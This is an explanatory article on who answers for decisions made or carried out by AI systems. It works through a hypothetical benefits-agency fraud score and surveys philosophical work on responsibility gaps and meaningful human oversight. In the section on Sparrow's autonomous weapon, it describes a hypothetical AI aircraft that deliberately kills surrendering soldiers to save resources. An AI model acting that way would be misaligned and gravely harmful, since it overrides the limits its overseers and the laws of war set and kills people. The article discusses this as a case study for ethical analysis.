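# Human accountability for decisions made or carried out by AI systems

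## What it means to answer for an automated decision

Human accountability for AI decisions concerns who must answer when an AI system has recommended, made or carried out a decision that affects people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) lists student loans, social benefits, speeding tickets and tax returns among the things computers now largely decide in some countries. Judges in several American states consult computed risk scores when they sentence defendants. The subject draws on moral philosophy, law, public administration and the engineering study of how people work with machines. Automation can leave nobody able to explain a harmful decision, and it can also put the blame on an employee who had very little say in it.

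At a hypothetical benefits agency, software compares each claim with payroll and address records and gives it a fraud score from 0 to 100. Any claim above 80 goes to a caseworker as suspected fraud, and if he presses "confirm", the payment stops until the claimant resolves the matter. The company that built the software is the developer (EU law calls the party that puts a system on the market the provider). The agency is the deployer. It put the software to use, chose the cut-off of 80 and sets how many files a caseworker handles each day. The caseworker, who acts on the output, is the operator.

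Suppose a claimant's employer pays her early before a public holiday, so she is paid twice in one calendar month. The software counts the second payment as undeclared income and gives a score of 87. The caseworker confirms the result, and the claimant cannot pay her rent. Who has to answer to her, and for what?

### Accountability as a relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted a narrow definition because the word had become, in political use, "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and nobody can check whether an official is accountable if the term covers everything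 good about government.

The narrow meaning of accountability excludes transparency and control on their own. If the agency publishes a brochure about its software, it has explained itself to the public, but it was free to leave things out and no particular body can question it. Publishing the source code has the same defect, because transparency may give a forum information but does not oblige anyone to justify anything. A manager who can order the caseworker to confirm every flag has power over him, but the order involves no account of anyone's conduct.

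Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some require only reporting and debate. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even if never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often cannot punish anyone but may still get a claimant's money back.

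Bovens lists five kinds of forum, and a public agency such as the benefits office may have to answer to all of them at once. The political forum is the minister and parliament, the legal forum is the courts, and the administrative forum is auditors and ombudsmen. Professional bodies judge their own members, and charities or clients' groups may also demand an account, although they often have no power to impose consequences. Each forum applies its own standard. A court will ask whether the suspension was lawful, while an auditor may ask how much fraud the software caught for its price, so the agency can satisfy one and not the other.

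This is why calling an organisation "accountable" without saying to whom tells us so little. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) takes the example of the World Bank from the political scientists Grant and Keohane. The Bank is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. The caseworker may be in the same position. His manager reviews every week how many files he has closed, but the claimant has nobody to ask.

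A forum also has to decide who should appear before it. Decisions in large organisations pass through so many people that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. Bovens describes four ways round it. A forum can treat the organisation itself as the actor, so that it need not search for individuals. It can call the person at the top to answer for everyone below. It can pick any member and hold that member answerable for the whole, which works for a small cabinet but is unfair almost everywhere else. Or it can judge each person on what he or she actually did, which Bovens considers morally the most adequate strategy but which needs the most information. All four presuppose a single organisation. In the benefits office, however, some of the people involved work for a software company whose only tie to the case is a contract with the agency.

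### Accountability, responsibility and liability

In everyday speech, "responsible" has several senses, and different people can be responsible in different senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer analyses in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job (role responsibility). He got drunk and caused the loss of the ship (causal responsibility). Doctors judged him sane and so responsible for his actions (capacity-responsibility). Courts held him criminally and civilly liable, and he was morally to blame for the deaths. He blamed the winter storms, but storms can be responsible for a shipwreck only in the causal sense.

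Nearly everything in Hart's tale lands on one man. In the benefits office the same relations scatter:

- The early payday, the software's counting method and the caseworker's click all helped to cause the suspension.
- The head of the fraud unit has the duty to see that suspensions are sound, so the role responsibility is hers, though she never saw the file.
- If an ombudsman investigates, she has to explain the decision and may have to change the procedure. That is accountability.
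- Suppose the law makes the agency repay the missed money whether or not anyone was at fault. The agency then has the liability.
- Moral responsibility may rest with someone else again: an engineer at the developer who knew that early paydays produced false flags and kept quiet about it. She deserves blame, and no forum has called her.

Peter Cane (2016) argues in *Role Responsibility* that the role responsibility of public officials rests on their authority and power, not on their mental or physical capacities. On that view, the head of the unit's position is enough to make her answerable for a file she never opened.

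Lechterman describes a prominent view that nobody can be accountable for something without first being responsible for it. He contrasts this with the view of Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote a classic study of accountability and computers. She held that responsibility is sufficient for accountability but not necessary, so a person can have to answer for what a subordinate, a pet or a technical artefact did. Her position fits public administration much better, since ministers regularly account to parliament for things they did not do.

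Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that software itself could be accountable, though not responsible, because people can modify or delete a program that behaves badly. The philosopher Deborah Johnson objected that treating programs as moral agents draws attention away from the people who build and use them. Bovens's definition gives another reason to doubt the proposal, because a program that can be deleted faces a consequence of sorts but has no obligation to justify what happened to the claimant.

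### The control condition and the knowledge condition

A forum can question the caseworker without showing that he did wrong, but to blame him it has to show that he met two conditions. The control condition requires that he could influence the outcome. The knowledge condition requires that he knew, or should have known, what he was doing and what it could cause. *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) traces this pair of ideas back at least to Aristotle. Philosophers usually treat each condition as necessary for moral responsibility and the two together as sufficient, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018).

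On one standard account, control means that the person could have done otherwise. The caseworker could have, in a minimal sense, because his screen has a "reject" button. But researchers at the University of York point out that people can override a system only where they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so. Suppose he receives 240 flags in an eight-hour day, which gives him two minutes for each, and cannot open the payroll records. It then seems doubtful that he has the kind of control that would justify blaming him. The York researchers also describe an earlier form of control, which is assessing whether a system is safe and well enough understood to be used at all. The agency had that control, and the developer had it to a degree.

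This kind of shift is common when public bodies automate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing, Bovens and Stavros Zouridis found in 2002 that responsibility for individual decisions had moved from "street-level" officials, who deal with citizens, to the managers and computer experts who turn policy into algorithms.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the knowledge condition gives the example of an accident. John presses a wall button, believing that it works the light. Instead it starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John caused the injury, but he did not know what he was doing, which ordinarily excuses him. The excuse is weaker if his ignorance was his own fault, for instance because he threw away the instructions unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. Philosophers have proposed four things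 he would need to be aware of to be responsible: what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what may follow from it and what he could do instead. They dispute whether all four are necessary.

The caseworker knows that he is stopping a payment and that this hurts people, but not that the score of 87 comes from a double payday. If his training notes warned about early wages and he skipped them, he resembles the John who ignored the sign. If nobody outside the developer knew of the fault, he has a better excuse, but its strength depends on how specific foresight has to be. Some philosophers require a belief about the exact kind of harm that occurred, while others require only a belief that someone might be harmed. Almost any caseworker would meet the looser standard, because anyone who has used such software for a month knows that some of its flags are wrong.

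Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when blame seems due but no human meets both conditions. The agency may still have to explain itself and repay the claimant, because neither duty requires that anyone be to blame.

### Advising, deciding and acting alone

How much control the caseworker has depends partly on what the agency has handed over to the software. Engineers have long graded such handovers, a practice that the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to a ten-level scale Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added that designers can automate different kinds of work to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the benefits office, the software does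 all the gathering and analysis and the caseworker keeps only the choice, so he now reviews verdicts instead of investigating claims.

A coarser division is usually enough for accountability, and Lechterman gives the common labels. With a human "in the loop", the system advises and nothing happens until a person acts, as in the office described so far. With a human "on the loop", the system carries out its own decisions while a person monitors it and can intervene. For example, the agency could have payments stop at midnight unless the caseworker objects. With the human "out of the loop", the system stops the payment and sends a letter, and no official looks at the file unless the claimant complains.

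The software might produce the same 87 in all three arrangements, but what the caseworker has to answer for would differ. In the first, he has to justify an act. In the second, he has to justify letting something pass, perhaps a file he never opened. In the third, he has done nothing, and any account has to come from whoever decided to run the system unattended.

AI agents, which receive a goal and carry out a series of actions without approval for each one, have prompted finer scales of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) describes five levels, from a user who directs every action to one who can only watch the activity logs and use an emergency off switch. One level below full autonomy, the agent asks for approval when it fails or reaches a risky point, and the paper leaves open how to prevent "meaningless approvals" at this level. The benefits office has the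 same difficulty with much simpler software. A person can be in the loop on an organisation chart even though their confirmation changes nothing, and courts and regulators have had to work out tests for when such a step counts as a human decision.

### How automation clarifies or obscures who answers

Software can make decisions easier to account for than they were in paper bureaucracies, which were often bad at accountability. Bovens, writing about organisations in general, blamed poor accountability on the interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Suppose the agency replaces the score with a fixed rule that suspends a claim when recorded income exceeds declared income by more than £300 in a calendar month. A log keeps the figures, the version of the rule, the official who approved that version and the caseworker who applied it. The claimant's adviser could find the double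 payday in minutes, and the ombudsman would know whom to ask why the rule did not allow for it. Lechterman calls documentation and record-keeping banal but often overlooked, and recommends them together with a clear division of responsibility during development.

A fixed rule treats everyone alike whatever their circumstances, and the official a claimant meets may have no power to depart from it. But the claimant can at least see the rule she is arguing against.

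A person cannot answer for a decision based on a score they cannot explain. In 2016, a civil society organisation's examination of a risk-scoring tool used in American courts revealed that judges did not fully understand how the tool arrived at its probabilities, partly because the method was proprietary. Disclosure alone may not help much. Lechterman cites the discussion site Reddit, which published the code behind its automated content moderation, but leading computer scientists interpreted it in conflicting ways.

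Dividing work among many people can obscure who is responsible for a failure, even when each part is easy to understand. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The investigators Leveson and Turner found software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. They concluded that it was hard to blame any one person, since each failing might have been harmless without the others. Lechterman thinks better records would resolve some such cases, but that in others the contributions are too entangled for anyone to separate. The wrongful suspension looks like a case that records could resolve, because the payroll feed, the model, the cut-off and the click each had someone responsible for it, who can be identified if their names were recorded.

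A nominal approval is harder to detect because the log shows the caseworker's name, the time and the word "confirmed", just as it would if he had spent an hour on the file. When the ombudsman asks why he stopped the payment, he can reply that the score was 87. The reasons for that score are with the developer, which has a contract with the agency and has never had to explain anything to the claimant.

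## The argument that sometimes nobody is responsible

With good records, an ombudsman could work out who contributed what to the wrongful suspension at the benefits office. Some philosophers think that in other cases even perfect records would not help, because nobody involved had enough control or knowledge to deserve blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn will regularly produce such cases, and he gave the problem its name. In much of the later literature, writers try to find somebody to hold responsible, though a few think it might be better not to.

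### Matthias's argument from lost control

Matthias began with the way people already divide responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. The operating manual tells the operator what to expect, and that knowledge gives her control. The same division applies even to a candle, whose manual is unwritten. Someone who burns his house down with a working candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

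His argument that learning machines upset this division has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the facts and could choose between courses of action.
2. Developers cannot predict or control what a learning machine will do in a particular situation.
3. Operators cannot do so either.
4. Therefore nobody can justly take the blame for some of the harm that such machines do.

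Most of the article defends the claim about developers. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every instruction, so any error is hers and she can find it. In an expert system, which derives conclusions from stored facts and rules, she no longer follows the order in which the program works, but she can still read and correct the rules. A neural network has no rules to read. It stores what it has learned across a large table of numbers, and she can find out what that is only by running test cases and checking the output. Testing is even less informative with reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, because the system keeps changing after it enters service. It has to make mistakes to learn, so its developer has to allow them.

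Matthias describes a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

Operators get less attention, but Matthias points out that a person cannot supervise a machine that has better information or works too fast for them, such as the controller for sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. Requiring a supervisor would also defeat the purpose of some systems in some places. For example, a system that looks for cancer cells in biopsy images is useful in remote districts because no senior pathologist works there.

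Society could avoid the gap by giving up learning machines, but Matthias did not think this was realistic. He left open how morality and law should deal with the gap.

One of Matthias's own examples raises a problem for his argument. A technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss, as it does with other accidents. He sees no responsibility gap in this case, but he does see one when a rover that has taught itself to judge terrain falls into a hole. If the two cases differ, it must be because somebody ought to be to blame for the second loss, and Matthias never quite explains why.

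### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) describes a case in which it is hard to accept that nobody is responsible. An aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The system attacks them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a targeting error. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

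Sparrow holds that an army fights justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He says that killing without this accountability treats the enemy like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents in war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but the weapon may attack the wrong targets even if they were not. They may have warned the army that this sometimes happens, in which case whoever used the weapon anyway accepted the risk. A system that learns from experience can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

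The commanding officer seems to be the remaining candidate for responsibility. Armies already hold officers responsible when an artillery shell lands off target, because the officer accepted that risk by giving the order to fire. Sparrow thinks the same reasoning applies to autonomous weapons as long as "autonomous" means only "hard to predict". But the new weapons are supposed to choose their own targets. Once a weapon really does so, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, so a court that convicted the officer would be convicting him for a choice he did not make.

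An army could try to punish the machine itself by destroying it or docking any wages it earned. Sparrow argues that this would be punishment only if the machine suffered in such a way that people would feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person. Armies want robots so that they need not risk soldiers, but they would have to worry about risking this machine too.

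Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children can make decisions in battle, so the officers who send them do not control what they do, but the children understand too little to deserve punishment. He expects that autonomous weapons will also be able to make decisions without being fit to punish for the foreseeable future. He concludes that armies should not deploy such weapons, because it would be unfair to the officer to hold him responsible and unfair to the dead to hold nobody responsible.

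The comparison with child soldiers may support the opposite of Sparrow's conclusion, because most people would severely blame an officer who sent a child to fight, even though he did not control whom the child shot. Sparrow also limited his argument to future weapons. He did not think the "fire and forget" missiles of his day raised any moral question that other long-range weapons did not.

### How much control blame requires

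Both arguments depend on a demanding idea of control. In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Tatdanai Khomkhunsorn (2025) borrows a distinction between strong control, which is full and direct, and weak control, which is partial or indirect, and argues that weak control is enough for responsibility. This fits how people judge ordinary cases. A bus company does not control each turn of the steering wheel, but it is to blame if it sends out a bus with brakes it knows are worn.

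Johannes Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes the same premise in the military case. He argues that commanders have some control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and partly defends a general principle that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also looks for responsibility in the chain of command. Sparrow could reply that an officer who decides where to send a weapon still does not decide whom it kills.

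But his reply would work only if nobody else could be responsible for what an autonomous agent does, and that seems false. A man who hires a killer is to blame for the murder, even though the killer is an adult who makes up his own mind. Unlike that man, the officer never wanted the prisoners dead. This gives him a better defence, and any blame he deserves must be for the risk he took.

A separate difficulty is how much a person has to foresee. Matthias considered a manufacturer that knows 97 per cent of its lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance. He dismissed such figures because they do not guarantee that any particular lift will work, but he seems to dismiss them too quickly. Suppose the benefits agency knows from its tests that 3 per cent of flags are wrong. A caseworker who confirms 240 flags a day will stop about seven sound claims. The agency does not know which seven,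 but it can hardly say that it did not foresee the harm.

Matthias's argument is stronger when a machine does something of a kind that nobody had considered. For example, the software might start to flag people who have recently changed their surname. The agency could not have predicted this from its figures for early paydays. Khomkhunsorn sets aside the knowledge condition, arguing that anyone who deploys a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon should foresee a risk to life. This may be true of cars and weapons, but it does not address the surname example.

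### Tracing blame back to the decision to deploy

A driver may be too drunk to control his car when he hits a pedestrian. People still blame him, because he had control when he decided to drink. *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) describes how the same reasoning might apply to AI, since somebody had control when they chose to put the system in charge. If blame always traces back to such a choice, responsibility gaps do not exist.

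Khomkhunsorn compares a driver who chose to drink with one whose drink somebody secretly spiked. They are equally unfit to drive, and each kills a pedestrian. Only the first is to blame, because he could foresee that drinking would put others at risk. An agency that buys fraud software without testing it is like the first driver, because it too could foresee a risk to others.

But an agency can deploy software with great care. Suppose it tests the system for a year, finds that it makes half as many mistakes as the caseworkers did, and gives claimants a quick way to appeal. Then an early payday makes the system wrongly flag a claimant, a kind of error the tests did not cover. The agency could have prevented this by never buying the software, but the claimant's employer could also have prevented it by paying her on the usual date. Tracing works for the drunk driver because his earlier choice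 was already wrong. If people are also to blame for whatever results from a reasonable choice, careful deployers are as much to blame as careless ones.

Defenders of tracing can accept this. According to Mainz and colleagues, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp hold that in such cases either somebody is indirectly responsible or the harm is blameless. Khomkhunsorn uses the same idea and gives the example of an attentive driver, within the speed limit, who kills a pedestrian who suddenly runs into the road. The driver may feel terrible, but he meant no harm, was not negligent or reckless, and could not have prevented the death, so it would be a mistake to keep looking for someone to blame.

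A harm for which nobody can be blamed leaves a responsibility gap only if blame was due in the first place. Himmelreich's definition of a gap, which Mainz and colleagues quote, requires that a normal human being who had done what the machine did would have been responsible. A human investigator who had both payslips in front of her and never looked at the dates would have been careless, but software that makes the same mistake cannot be. People who believe in gaps judge the harm by what a person in the machine's place would deserve. Sceptics ask what the people actually involved did wrong, and if the answer is nothing, they consider the harm an accident.

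According to Khomkhunsorn, sceptics such as Tigard (*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, 2020) and Königs (2022) hold that the usual ways of assigning responsibility to the people involved still work for AI. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the debate repeats older disputes about responsibility, including one over the importance of "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude.

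The sceptics seem to be right about benefits software, since a fraud score is not very different from a spreadsheet, which nobody would call negligent. Sparrow's aircraft is a harder case because he stipulates that it acted deliberately and for reasons. How often the kind of responsibility gap he describes occurs therefore depends on how closely real machines come to resemble his aircraft.

### Accepting some gaps, or taking responsibility without blame

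Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that society can tolerate some responsibility gaps because it already does. Bridges occasionally collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and people go on building them. On their view, a society that introduces a technology has to reduce the total risk and keep the risk to each person low. This protects individuals better than only counting lives saved, which could justify putting all the danger on a few people. They hold that if engineers keep failures as rare as the technology allows, the remaining accidents for which nobody is to blame are not a moral problem.

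Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable. They object that Simpson and Müller assume an answer to the question in dispute, because nobody yet knows what precautions are reasonable for AI, whereas engineers do know this for bridges. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also distrust a standard that only engineers can judge. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have been moving away from relying only on doctors' opinions about acceptable practice, partly because a profession may protect its own members.

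Another response is that people should take responsibility even when they are not to blame. Trystan Goetze defends this view in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Goetze compares developers to the parents of a child who has broken something. The parents did not control the child and perhaps could not have known what it would do, but others still expect them to apologise, explain and clean up.

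Goetze calls this vicarious responsibility and bases it on "moral entanglement". Part of a parent's identity is bound up with the child, and it is unclear how far the parent's own actions led to the child's. In Goetze's view, technologists are entangled in the same way with what they build because it comes from their professional role. Goetze thinks they should be available to explain what a system decided, apologise for its errors and repair them. If nobody can explain how the system reaches its decisions, they should replace it.

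This suits the case of the careful agency. The claimant would get an apology and a correction, and nobody would have to pretend an official had been negligent. However, Goetze says that the people who use a system are entangled with it too. In the benefits office, the entangled people would include the developer's engineers, the managers who bought the software and perhaps the caseworker, who had no say in the purchase. Parents know whose child it is, but when several organisations are entangled with one system, each can wait for another to apologise, and entanglement alone does not settle which of them should.

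### Four gaps, and what a payment closes

Matthias treated moral and legal responsibility together for most of his article. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think he and Sparrow focused too narrowly on blame, and distinguish four responsibility gaps.

In a *culpability gap*, the kind Matthias described, something bad has happened and everyone who contributed has a good excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think such gaps existed before machine learning, because large organisations had long produced them through the problem of many hands. Self-driving cars make the problem worse because the driver, the manufacturer, software suppliers, other drivers whose data trained the system, and regulators may all have influenced one crash.

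A *moral accountability gap* arises when people cannot explain their own conduct to each other. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system and cannot tell her patient the reasons for the diagnosis. She may have done nothing wrong, and the patient may not want to blame her. But people ordinarily expect each other to explain their actions, and having to do so makes them think about the effects of what they do.

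A *public accountability gap* concerns officials who owe an explanation to a forum in Bovens's sense. The gap widens as discretion shifts from street-level officials to computer experts, many of whom work for private companies that keep their methods secret. Citizens may not know whom to approach if several agencies have passed on and altered the data.

The *active responsibility gap* arises before any harm occurs, when the people who build or use a system do not see preventing harm as their duty, or lack the ability or motivation to do it. A manager may believe that her product benefits the public and that its effect on privacy is somebody else's concern. Soldiers may know the law but have too little training, or be under too much pressure from superiors, to use a weapon lawfully.

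Now suppose the benefits agency pays the claimant £900 for her missed rent and her trouble. A rule of strict liability, which requires payment whether or not anyone was at fault, might oblige it to do so. The payment has different effects on the four gaps:

| Gap | In the benefits office | What the £900 does |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Blame seems due, but everyone has an excuse | Makes good her loss, without showing that anyone was at fault |
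| Moral accountability | The caseworker cannot explain to her why he stopped the payment | Nothing |
| Public accountability | The agency cannot give the ombudsman the reasons for the score | Nothing, unless her claim forces the agency to disclose them |
| Active responsibility | The developer's engineers do not think it their job to test for early paydays | Encourages testing only if the developer bears enough of the cost |

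So the payment closes none of the gaps completely. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count compensation among the purposes of blaming people, which is why payment can partly replace blame. They warn that a rich company may treat payments as an ordinary expense, and that liability does not cover risky behaviour until it has provably harmed someone. They propose designing organisations and technology together for "meaningful human control", so that the people in charge have the knowledge and ability their roles require.

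Khomkhunsorn's 2025 reply to them accepts most of this scheme but drops the culpability gap. Khomkhunsorn thinks that where harm is not blameless, weak control is enough to make somebody culpable. Khomkhunsorn sees a more urgent problem in how people who rely on automation stop experiencing its results as their own, which leaves them less ready to explain those results and less alert to what others may reasonably expect of them. If this is right, an agency could identify who was to blame for every wrongful suspension and still employ people who felt that the suspensions had nothing to do with them.

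### The wish to punish somebody

People who have suffered a serious wrong often want someone punished for it, even after they are compensated. Retributive justice gives people exactly what they deserve, but when a robot causes the harm, there may be nobody who deserves punishment. In 2016 John Danaher called this mismatch between the strong human desire to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves it a *retribution gap*. He was concerned that people might satisfy the desire with a scapegoat.

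The best objection is that retributive justice requires only that wrongdoers get what they deserve, so it has not failed when a death has no wrongdoer. A family may be furious when a flood destroys their house, but that is not a retribution gap. On this view, Danaher has identified a fact about human psychology that makes unfair punishment more likely, and the remedy is to resist the desire to punish. The gap can still do harm, because a court or an employer under public pressure may find it easier to punish the nearest employee than to tell a grieving family that nobody is to blame.

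### Whether a gap can be worth having

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher later argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He discusses dilemmas in which a person must sacrifice one obligation to meet another. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it faces such a dilemma, and whatever she does, she may feel for years that she did wrong. Danaher suggests that handing the choice to a machine could reduce this moral and psychological burden. But somebody has to decide how the machine ranks patients, so part of the burden may just move to the person who wrote the rule.

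Mainz and colleagues make a broader argument that does not depend on a dilemma or on anyone feeling distress. In their main example, which resembles the benefits office case, a government must decide whether human officials or an AI system will assess applications for financial aid. Both make the same number and kinds of mistakes, but readers are asked to assume that if the AI system wrongly refuses someone, nobody is fully responsible. Mainz and colleagues argue that this gap gives some reason to choose the AI system, because it is bad for a person to be responsible for a wrong. Most people would choose the officials because of the same gap.

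Making an error is obviously bad for a person if she loses her job or feels guilty. The claim is that it is bad for her even without such effects. An example is a fight that puts your daughter Anna and another girl in hospital. One attacked and the other defended herself, and nobody will ever find out who did which. You would still hope, for Anna's own sake, that she was not the attacker. If being at fault is bad for a person in itself, a government that lets people make errors that a machine could make instead exposes them to an avoidable harm.

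Mainz and colleagues consider the objection that officials would also lose the value of being responsible for *right* decisions. They reply with a calculation. Let each right decision be worth +10 to the official who makes it and each wrong one −10. If officials are right only four times in ten, the average value of a decision is

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2,

whereas the machine scores 0, because nobody is responsible for what it does. On those figures automation is better for the officials. But few agencies would keep staff who were wrong more often than right. If they are right nine times in ten, the average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = +8, and the officials are better off making the decisions themselves.

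Their other reply is that wrong decisions may count for more than right ones. If they counted equally, a recruiter who judges two applications correctly would score 20, and so would one who judges three correctly and rejects a fourth out of racial prejudice. Almost anyone would rather be the first recruiter. Wrong decisions do seem to count for more when they come from prejudice. But for officials who are right nine times in ten, a wrong decision would have to count more than nine times as much as a right one before the machine scored higher, and misreading a payslip does not seem bad enough for a person's life to count that much.

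The more serious objection is that the benefit goes to the official, whose record stays clean. Because the machine is no more accurate than she was, applicants will suffer as many wrongful refusals as before, and none of them will be able to ask the person who refused them for an explanation or an apology. Mainz and colleagues acknowledge good reasons for wanting someone to be responsible, including the victim's claim to redress, and they say only that the officials' interest is one consideration among several.

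## When a human's approval counts as a decision

When a caseworker at a benefits office presses "confirm" to stop a payment, the agency's log records that a person made the decision, even if he had no realistic alternative. This record matters because several legal systems give people extra rights when no human made the decision about them. An agency therefore has a reason to keep a person confirming decisions, even if that person never changes an outcome.

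### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Critics of these weapons often asked for a person in or on the loop, but *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) points out that a person's presence achieves little if the machine works far faster than people can follow. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to define what else is needed.

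Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of ordinary responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that produced it was her own and would have responded to strong reasons against the action. A victim of brainwashing fails the first requirement, and a man whose agoraphobia stops him from going outside to help an injured neighbour fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both requirements to a larger process, made up of the machine, the people around it and the rules they work under.

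Their first condition is *tracking*. The whole system has to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and somebody has to be able to verify this. To make the idea precise, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would have happened if the facts had been different. For the benefits office this gives two conditions:

1. If the claimant had hidden income, the office would have stopped her payment.
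2. If she had not, the office would have left it alone.

An office that stops every flagged payment may do well on the first and still fail the second whenever an employer pays early. Good results on past cases are not enough either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but was then found to be detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures.

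The same two conditions apply to the caseworker's approval. If he would have confirmed the 87 whether or not the claimant had hidden income, his approval adds nothing to the software's result.

Tracking does not require a person to approve each case. The reasons that count may be those of a legislator or a designer, so a fixed rule that somebody tested carefully could be under meaningful human control. Tracking also does not guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war because she wants the military advantage. The weapon does what she wants, so it is under her control, and she is to blame for the attack.

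Under the second condition, *tracing*, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that other people may legitimately blame her for those effects. The name recalls the argument about the drunk driver, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want somebody to meet the condition before anything goes wrong, so that she can prevent it.

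The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose the developer's engineers know that early paydays cause false flags but assume that caseworkers will catch them. The caseworkers accept that catching errors is their job, but they believe the software already checks pay dates. No one meets both requirements, because the engineers understand the fault but only the caseworkers feel responsible for it. In a military version of this case, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

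Kozlovski finds two weaknesses in the scheme. It does not specify how much a person must understand, which could range from the system's usual behaviour to its inner workings. It also offers little guidance on cases in which the reasons do not favour one answer. For example, a claimant might really have hidden £40 of earnings in a month when her child was in hospital. One careful official might suspend the payment and another might not, without either making a mistake. Because such a case has no single right answer, nobody can check whether the software tracked it. A human decision may matter most in these cases, but the caseworker's screen does not distinguish them from any others marked 87.

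### What an overseer needs

Tracking and tracing concern the system as a whole, so an office could satisfy both while one exhausted caseworker approves whatever he sees. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) instead ask what an individual needs to reduce the risks an AI system creates. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

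A person overseeing an AI system needs *causal power*, the ability to change the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does an objection the organisation ignores by default. She also needs *epistemic access*, or enough knowledge to notice a risk and pick a remedy, though not perfect knowledge. She needs *self-control*, the ability to choose an action and carry it out. Somebody who has not slept lacks it, and so may a normal person whose job is so dull that her mind inevitably wanders. Finally, she needs *fitting intentions*. A racist who supervises a university admissions system and marks down the black applicants it ranked highly has plenty of power and knowledge but makes the outcome worse.

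According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, and effectiveness consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, an agency cannot make the caseworker responsible for wrongful suspensions by writing it into his job description. It has to let him open the payroll records and act on his rejections.

A workplace can undermine an overseer's intentions even if no one there is racist. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to check hiring software for unfairness and also has to interview only the best candidates. If the remedy for unfairness is to invite people the software ranked lower, correcting it counts against her in her other duty. They also warn that making overseers accountable can backfire. If the caseworker has to file a report each time he rejects a flag but not when he confirms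 one, he has a reason to confirm flags even when he has doubts.

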